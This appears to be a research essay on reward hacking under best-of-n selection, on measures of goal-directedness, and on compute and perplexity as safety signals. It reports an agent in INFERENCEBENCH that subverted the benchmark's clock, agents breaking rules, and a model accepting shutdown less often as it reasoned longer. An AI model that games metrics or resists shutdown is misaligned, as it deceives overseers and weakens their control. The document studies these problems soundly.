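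*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that heavy tails also undermine limits on KL divergence. Suppose that an output from the base policy has a proxy score above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy could return an output scoring above 1,000 in 1% of cases, which adds about 10 points or more to the average. Such outputs have a base probability of one in a billion, yet the divergence is only about 0.15 nats. It would be about 5,000 nats if scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Under the heavy-tailed distribution, returning an output above 100,000 once in 10,000 cases also adds about 10 points or more, for a divergence of only 0.0024 nats. If error alone produces these high scores, neither policy improves true quality.

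The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models for heavy tails by examining their scores on tens of thousands of texts. Most of the distributions looked close to normal, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores. The best one scored about 2 points above average, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of divergence and raise the average score by only 0.02 points.

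True quality would keep rising if the errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the decline in the experiments by Gao and colleagues came from errors that depended on quality. This can happen even with an unbiased proxy. In one of their examples, the errors average zero at every level of quality, but only outputs within one standard deviation of average quality have any error. Almost all the extreme scores then belong to these outputs, so strong selection almost always picks an output at most one standard deviation better than average.

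### Tests on real answers

For any real reward model, we can check the top of the ranking directly. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of outputs at quantile u of the proxy score. Since the winner's quantile has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, the expected quality of best-of-n is

$$V_n = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du$$

Nearly half of best-of-64 winners come from the top 1% of the reward model's ranking. If the reward model is wrong only in the top 0.1%, best-of-16 picks an output from that range less than 2% of the time, while best-of-10,000 almost always does. Ordinary tests of reward models average over the whole ranking, so they can easily miss such a flaw.

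Gui and colleagues applied this check to public data with 32 answers per prompt on five tasks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. They tested 13 reward models on each task. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of the ranking was worse than the average answer, and all six were in programming.

One of those six reward models gave its best results with two candidates, and by 32 candidates the share of correct programs had dropped by 5.9 percentage points. With three others, selection lowered that share from the start, and best-of-32 was 8 to 17 points worse than a single draw.

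Quality therefore fell only in exceptional cases for these reward models, at least up to 32 candidates. It can also fall in other settings when n is much larger or the reward model is weaker. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ran best-of-8,192 on GSM8K arithmetic problems. Selecting with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single draw, while three larger reward models raised it by 4% to 13%.

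How an operator presents answers to the reward model can also matter. In a separate test, Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each mathematics problem. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at 64 candidates when the model received each question and answer together. When it received only the answers, accuracy peaked at 4 candidates and was 6 percentage points lower by 256. The missing question doesn't fully explain this drop, because there was no clear decline when they masked the question but kept the usual chat format.

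### A robot with a flawed simulator

The same problem can occur when a robot chooses actions. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated robot arm that follows written instructions, such as placing an apple on a plate, while avoiding obstacles and human hands. At each decision, the robot's policy proposes N short sequences of movements. A verifier simulates each sequence and scores it for safety and progress, and the robot carries out the one with the highest score.

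The researchers could make the verifier perfect by giving it the simulator that determined the actual outcomes. They also created three flawed verifiers, one with random errors of about 10 centimetres in object positions and two that made the arm respond too strongly or too weakly. The results below cover 60 tasks with ten attempts each, and the last column averages over the three flawed verifiers.

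| | No selection (N = 1) | N = 75, perfect verifier | N = 75, flawed verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a safety violation | 10.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Attempts completed safely | 43.8% | 49.8% | 47.0% |

An attempt involves up to 40 decisions with 75 candidates each, or up to 249 selection bits, whether or not the verifier has flaws. The same number of bits more than halved violations in one case and barely reduced them in the other.

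On average, selection with a flawed verifier was slightly better than no selection, but in some groups of tasks the gains disappeared at large N. When the robot worked near people at the hardest level and the verifier overestimated the arm's response, violations rose from 10% at N = 30 to 18% at N = 75. That is four more attempts out of 50, and the researchers picked this group after seeing the results. Additional runs gave a similar rise, from 13% to 20%. The verifier's predicted score also fell in this group, so it isn't a clear case of a proxy score rising while true quality falls.

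A frying-pan task with errors in the predicted positions is a clearer case. As N increased from 5 to 75, the predicted score of the chosen movements rose from 0.119 to 0.196, but their score in the accurate simulator fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed the task, although it always did when the verifier was perfect.

Filtering out every movement that the verifier predicts to be unsafe doesn't solve the problem. Khattar and colleagues tested such a filter on saved decisions, again with errors in the predicted positions. The selected movement was still unsafe in 95 decisions with 5 candidates, and in 161 decisions with 75 candidates. A larger pool contains more unsafe movements that the verifier wrongly predicts to be safe, and no rule based only on its predictions can distinguish them from safe ones.

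### Softer selection

Soft best-of-n lets an operator keep all the candidates but rely less on the top score. It picks each candidate with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). Setting λ to 0 gives the base policy, and a larger λ strengthens selection.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose a way to set λ. The operator first obtains true scores for a sample of outputs, perhaps from a slower and better judge. The best λ is the one at which a higher proxy score no longer goes with higher true quality among the outputs the system returns. In one test, the researchers reversed the relation between the two scores for the top 5% of responses. With about 50 or more candidates, soft selection with a tuned λ gave about 10% more true quality than ordinary best-of-n. When a higher proxy score always went with lower true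 quality, the best setting was λ = 0.

The method assumes that true quality has at most one peak or trough as selection gets stronger. Khalaf and colleagues state this as a theorem for any bounded measure of true quality, but it does not hold for all of them. Suppose answers are correct in the top 0.1% of the ranking, wrong in the next 9.9%, correct from there down to the median, and wrong below it. Best-of-n is then right 61% of the time at n = 3, about 5% at n = 45 and 63% at n = 1,000. Gui and colleagues give a more careful theorem, which states that the best-of-n curve has no more turns than Q(u) does. An operator who finds one peak may therefore not have found the best setting.

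In the robot experiment, soft selection reduced violations at N = 75 from 7.8% to 5.2% for the verifier that underestimated the arm's response, and from 9.5% to 7.2% for the one that overestimated it. The improvement was smaller for errors in position. No single setting was best for every kind of error. The researchers compared the settings on the same tasks they used to report the results.

Capping the number of candidates may work as well as soft selection. For each combination of task and reward model, Gui and colleagues chose a cap using half of the task's data and tested it on the other half. In the six combinations where the top of the ranking was bad, both the caps and a form of soft selection raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32.

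### Pessimistic scoring

Huang and colleagues instead change the selection rule so that drawing more candidates can't eventually ruin the result. They first bound how far best-of-N falls short of a good comparison policy. Let ε be the typical size of the proxy's error under the base policy, and let C measure how much likelier the comparison policy makes its own answers than the base policy does. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

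$$\frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

The first term shrinks as the system draws more candidates and becomes more likely to find a good answer. The second grows because best-of-N can make a rare, badly overrated answer up to N times as likely. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, the bound reaches its minimum of 0.19 at about 160 candidates. At 10,000 candidates it is 1, so it guarantees nothing. The bound describes the worst case, but Huang and colleagues construct examples in which the shortfall does grow this way.

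The proposed alternative discards every candidate that scores below a threshold. It goes through the rest in order, accepts each with a probability proportional to its margin above the threshold, and returns the first one accepted. An answer with twice the margin is only twice as likely to be accepted when considered, so one wildly overrated answer can't dominate. Once there are enough candidates that one will almost certainly be accepted, drawing more hardly changes the system's behaviour. In the example above, the corresponding bound is about 0.03 and stays there as N grows.

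That figure requires setting the rule's strictness from C and ε, which an operator doesn't usually know. The researchers reported the best strictness they found for each case. With the weakest reward model on GSM8K, the pessimistic rule raised accuracy by 0.9% over a single draw, while best-of-8,192 lowered it by 5.6%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-8,192 did slightly better, raising accuracy by 13.1% compared with 12.4% for the pessimistic rule. Many of the differences in their other tests were not statistically significant.

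*Best-of-Tails* (2026) tries to choose the degree of pessimism separately for each prompt by estimating the tail of the proxy scores from the candidates themselves. This requires no true scores, but two reward models can produce identical score distributions even when one ranks correct answers highest and the other ranks incorrect answers highest. Gui and colleagues lacked the data to test *Best-of-Tails* itself, but they found that a simple measure of the spread of the top scores poorly predicted where capping the number of candidates would help. Every measure that predicted this well required knowing which answers were correct.

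## Do these numbers track goal-directed behaviour or only compute spent?

How much computation a system uses, how far its behaviour moves from the base policy, and how strongly it pursues a goal are separate quantities, and any of them can be large while the others are small. Drawing a thousand identical answers takes a thousand times the computation of drawing one but doesn't change the behaviour. Behaviour can also change a great deal with very little computation and no goal. Suppose someone scrambles the output layer of a chess network so that in every position it plays an arbitrary legal move that the original network gave a 1% chance. The scrambled network diverges from the original by 6.6 bits per move, or 266 bits over a 40-move game, and loses nearly every game.

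A system can pursue a goal with little computation and no divergence from the base policy. Some chess networks, for example, play well from a single evaluation. When best-of-n works as intended, computation, divergence and success at the goal all rise together, so it is easy to mistake one for another. Telling them apart requires a measure of goal pursuit that uses neither the amount of computation nor the base policy.

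### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of this kind, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. In the paper's simplest example, a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and takes one step left or right. Suppose it steps toward the cheese 80% of the time.

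We first write the goal as a utility function, with +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Next we need predictions of how a mouse with this goal would act. A perfect optimizer would always get the cheese, but a clumsy mouse may want the cheese too. MacDermott and colleagues therefore make a separate prediction for every level of success, and each prediction is the most random policy that reaches that level. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and how well it does. For a single decision, the predictions have the form

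$$\pi_\beta(a) \propto e^{\beta\,U(a)}$$

where U(a) is the expected utility of action a. With β = 0 the predicted mouse moves at random, and as β grows it chooses the cheese more and more reliably.

We then choose the β that best predicts the real mouse, judged by the average logarithm of the probability given to its actual moves. Finally, we subtract the same average for a prediction that treats all A available actions as equally likely:

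$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(a) - \log\frac{1}{A}\right]$$

The best prediction for this mouse assigns 80% probability to the cheese side, which corresponds to β = ln 2. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's goal-directedness is therefore 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum with two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0.

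The score is also a difference between two KL divergences:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\text{random}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$$

The first term is the behaviour's divergence from random action, and the second is the part of that divergence the goal doesn't explain. A mouse that always steps left, wherever the cheese is, diverges from random by 1 bit. The goal of reaching the cheese explains none of that divergence, so the mouse's score is 0.

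In the table, a mouse draws possible moves from a base policy and makes the one that a scorer rates highest.

| Mouse | Selection bits | Divergence from its base policy | MEG for cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten draws from a random base policy; the scorer prefers the cheese side | 3.32 | 0.99 bits | 0.99 bits |
| Ten draws from a random base policy; the scorer prefers left | 3.32 | 0.99 bits | 0 |
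| Ten draws from a base policy that always steps left | 3.32 | 0 | 0 |
| One draw from a base policy trained to get the cheese | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

The first two mice have the same selection bits and the same divergence, but the second gets the cheese only half the time. The last mouse always gets the cheese and scores zero on both measures.

Multiplying the utilities by a constant or adding a constant to them doesn't change the score, and a system that can't affect an outcome scores zero for it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score can be made negative in such cases if preferred.

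### From the mouse to a cliff

In tasks with many steps, the algorithm works backwards from the last step. It values each action by what an equally imperfect agent would achieve afterwards, then adds up the scores of all the steps. If the goal is unknown, the algorithm can search over possible goals, represented by a small neural network, and return the highest score it finds.

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions on a 4-by-10 grid where an agent has to reach a corner without stepping onto a cliff along the top row. Wind pushes the agent one square toward the cliff with probability 0.3. The researchers scored optimal policies and policies that replaced some moves with random ones. They also made the task easier by adding goal squares.

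| Policy | MEG for the task's own reward | MEG for the best-fitting goal found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, one goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, four goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Moves at random 10% of the time | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Moves at random 50% of the time | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Moves at random 90% of the time | 0.008 | 0.09 |

With more goal squares, more policies succeed, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for them. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, which a narrower goal predicts well. In the first row, the goal found by the search scored lower than the task's true reward. The search can get stuck, so its result is only a lower bound.

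The third row shows why the score is a poor measure of danger. An agent that follows the optimal policy on nine moves out of ten can still be dangerous, but it scores only 2.4, against 37.8 for one that always follows it. The likely reason is that the predictions make serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, whereas an agent that sometimes moves at random is as likely to step off a cliff as to take a harmless detour.

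Computing the measure requires running different policies in the environment, so a log of past behaviour isn't enough. For an agent that works on the open internet, this would take a good simulator. The score also depends on the target variable chosen. The mouse that always steps left scores 0 for cheese, but would score a full bit if the target were its own position. With a flexible enough set of possible goals, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that there would be little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes. A low score can also be misleading, because the system may have a strong goal that nobody thought to test for.

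One of their theorems makes it a little easier to choose a target. If an agent's actions can affect next week's state only through tomorrow's, then its score for tomorrow's state is at least as high as its score for next week's. An auditor can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal by scoring the agent on an earlier state.

The score also applies only to the situations in which the behaviour occurred. Two policies that differ in a single early move can face different situations from then on and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest changing the environment and seeing which goals still predict the behaviour, but leave this to future work.

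### Ability and willingness in language models

Researchers have begun to test language models for goal-directedness in less formal ways. The main difficulty is separating goal-directedness from ability, since a model can fail a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't try. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use the abilities it has. For example, a model might measure blocks accurately when that is the whole task, but guess their heights when it has to build a tower from them. It then does worse on the tower than its abilities allow, and that gap is a sign of weak goal-directedness. The study tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on tasks that combine several abilities, and found that most were not fully goal-directed.

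This definition measures something that selection bits and divergence cannot, because a very capable model could score lower than a weak one. But a model that falls short on a combined task isn't always unwilling to do it. It may lose track of its measurements halfway through, in which case the shortfall reflects another missing ability.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) starts with ordinary capability tests, then alters the environment in controlled ways, which MEG does not do. It also gives the agent tasks with several goals, including some that are only means to others, and examines the model's internal representations, since two agents can behave identically for different reasons. None of these tests measures how many options the agent considered.

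### Longer reasoning can lower accuracy

Letting a model reason for longer usually makes it better at its task, as it should if computation tracks the pursuit of a goal. But in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) constructed tasks where longer reasoning often made models worse. In one set of tests, they gave the models different reasoning budgets. In the other, they let each model choose how long to reason, sampled five responses to every question, and compared the shortest with the longest.

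One task tells the model that it has, for example, an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statistics as distractions, and asks how many fruits it has. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right without reasoning, but only 85–90% with long reasoning. When DeepSeek R1 chose its own reasoning length on questions with five distractions, its accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest responses to 30% on its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was much steadier. When the distractions were snippets of Python code, Opus 4 fell to about 80% as its reasoning budget grew, while o3 improved.

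In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, which had little to do with the grades. Giving it a few worked examples largely fixed this.

When a model chooses how long to reason, confusion may cause a long response rather than result from it. The tests with fixed budgets avoid this problem, but some of the declines, such as R1's on the fruit questions, appeared only when the model chose its own length. Gema and colleagues also built these tasks to find failures. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned.

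The researchers then gave the models 15 sets of safety-related questions. One set was about how the model feels about situations such as being unplugged in favour of a better assistant. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and barely changed for R1. Results on most of the other sets were flat or noisy, and the researchers highlighted this set because its pattern was clear. With so many combinations of model and question set, a few clear trends could arise by chance. What a model writes about being unplugged is also weak evidence of what it would do, and Sonnet 4 often questioned whether its stated preference was real.

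Training can change the effect of longer reasoning too. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), an audio model's performance fell sharply when it reasoned at length, and after ordinary reinforcement learning, longer reasoning still gave no clear benefit. After training that also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. A version penalized for needless reasoning reached 77.1% with about 35 to 40 tokens.

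### Consistent errors and erratic ones

A system that pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to test whether longer reasoning makes failures more purposeful. They asked models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts. Bias is the error of the average answer, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. Their measure is the share of error that comes from variance:

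$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0. The tests covered science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family.

Errors were more erratic on questions that took longer reasoning. This could be because hard questions produce scattered guesses, so the researchers also compared responses to the same question. The longer half had clearly more erratic errors than the shorter half, with nearly the same accuracy. The same was true of programming attempts with more actions.

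Deliberately raising the reasoning budget had the opposite effect, making errors slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers had a much larger effect. With o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, while the bias stayed the same. If bias accounts for a tenth of the error in single answers, averaging 32 of them cuts the variance from 0.9 to about 0.03 and leaves the bias at 0.1, so error-incoherence falls from 90% to 22%. An auditor who knows only that a system used 32 times as many tokens can't tell whether its remaining errors have become more erratic or more consistent.

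Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced systems on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they acknowledge that the training objective in their tasks matched what people wanted reasonably well. If the objective were badly specified, they would expect consistent errors to dominate as models became more capable. Strong selection on a flawed proxy score is an example of optimizing a badly specified objective.

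The measure also treats rare but purposeful misbehaviour as erratic. Suppose an agent does the right thing in 90% of runs and the same harmful thing in the other 10%. With the squared-error version of the measure, the squared bias is 0.02 and the variance is 0.18, so error-incoherence is 90%. In general, an agent that makes one particular error with probability e scores 1 − e, so it looks more erratic as the error becomes rarer. This can't explain the result for longer and shorter responses, where accuracy was almost equal, but it weakens the case that erratic errors show the absence of a goal. Consistent errors don't show a goal either, since a model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia has just learned a wrong fact.

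Both studies used models from the first half of 2025, and later training may have changed the pattern, as it did for the audio model.

### One setting tried, and a clock within reach

A count of candidates also doesn't capture which actions they can include. *INFERENCEBENCH* (2026) gave AI agents two hours and one powerful GPU to make a language model answer requests as fast as possible. The agents could install software, change any setting or write their own server, but their instructions forbade swapping in another model or tampering with the evaluation. The score was the speedup over a basic server, and the agent's server had to keep 95% of the original model's accuracy on 500 test questions.

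In one run, GPT-5.3 Codex set up a server that reported a speed of 118 million tokens per second. The researchers concluded from the run's files and transcript that the agent had subverted the measurement without making the model faster. The server also passed the accuracy check, with 122 correct answers against a threshold of 121.6. An AI judge flagged 11 of the 180 runs for breaking the rules. People audited 50 runs and found none wrongly flagged and one violation that the judge had missed.

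These agents did very little visible search. Nearly all of them used the same serving program, vLLM, and the median run tried one set of non-default settings, which is 0 selection bits. An automatic parameter search given the same two hours reached an overall speedup of 11.5, compared with 8.1 for the best agent. But the parameter search could only choose among vLLM's documented settings, none of which alters the clock, so p is zero and the np bound puts its chance of tampering at zero however many settings it tries. The agents had access to the clock, and about 6% of their runs broke the rules after trying hardly any candidates.

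Calculating selection bits also requires assuming that a system keeps the best candidate it finds, but agents often didn't. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average speedup of 3.9, but the best working servers it had measured would have averaged 7.8. Some agents broke a good server with a late change.

The researchers also gave three Claude models 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. Opus 4.5's score rose from 2.42 at one hour to 3.37 at two, then fell to 3.24 at eight. The researchers attribute the drop partly to more failed and rule-breaking runs at longer budgets, and suggest that extra time gave the agents more chances to chase the metric. The drop is much smaller than the standard error of about 1 at two hours, so this is only a hint that more time leads to more cheating.

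### Computation as a rough warning sign

The best argument for monitoring computation and bits is that a provider can log tokens and candidates for every job, whereas MEG requires a simulator, a target variable and often a guess at the goal. A warning sign can also be useful without being accurate. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 jobs pursue something harmful, and that 15 of those and 98 of the 980 harmless jobs exceed some compute threshold. Reviewers who look only at the 113 jobs above the threshold would find that 13% are harmful, compared with 2% of all jobs.

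Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous plans take more computation to find. If so, there is some reason to expect search effort to correlate with danger. Drawing more candidates also raises the maximum probability of every rare harm if the model, the score and the available actions stay the same. An operator whose jobs normally use 20 candidates has good reason to look at a job that used 20,000.

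The correlation can easily reverse when those conditions change. In the robot study, the same number of candidates prevented far fewer safety violations when the verifier was flawed, and in Wahi's three-output example, the policy that moved further had the smaller error. The result by Marklund and colleagues depends on how much the designer has conveyed about the true objective, which a count of candidates doesn't include. Judged by token count, an agent that spends thousands of tokens checking whether it has permission to delete a file will also look worse than one that deletes it without checking.

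Developers can also get under a threshold on run-time computation by distilling a search into the model's weights, so the threshold would catch mainly those who hadn't tried to avoid it. On this evidence, a sudden rise within one unchanged system is worth investigating, but a comparison of readings from two systems is a very weak guide to which is more dangerous.

### A limit on perplexity

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and suggested perplexity as the measure. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, which is 3 bits per token. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had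 argued in a post that developers could use perplexity to compare their models and agree on safety standards. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and discusses the post in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Perplexity here describes the model after pretraining, before reinforcement learning or any search at run time, so it misses the optimization those add. Selection bits have roughly the opposite limitation, because they are counted from the trained model and so miss the optimization already done in training. A model that answers once has the same perplexity as the same model using best-of-60,000, although the second applies 15.9 selection bits.

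Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and called the measure an excellent research tool. But he objected to basing a limit on it, because the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and because such a limit would push developers toward more reinforcement learning.

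In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a general capabilities index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading developers, a cap would slow progress by at most about half. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, particularly once a cap left further training and run-time computation as the only ways to improve a model.
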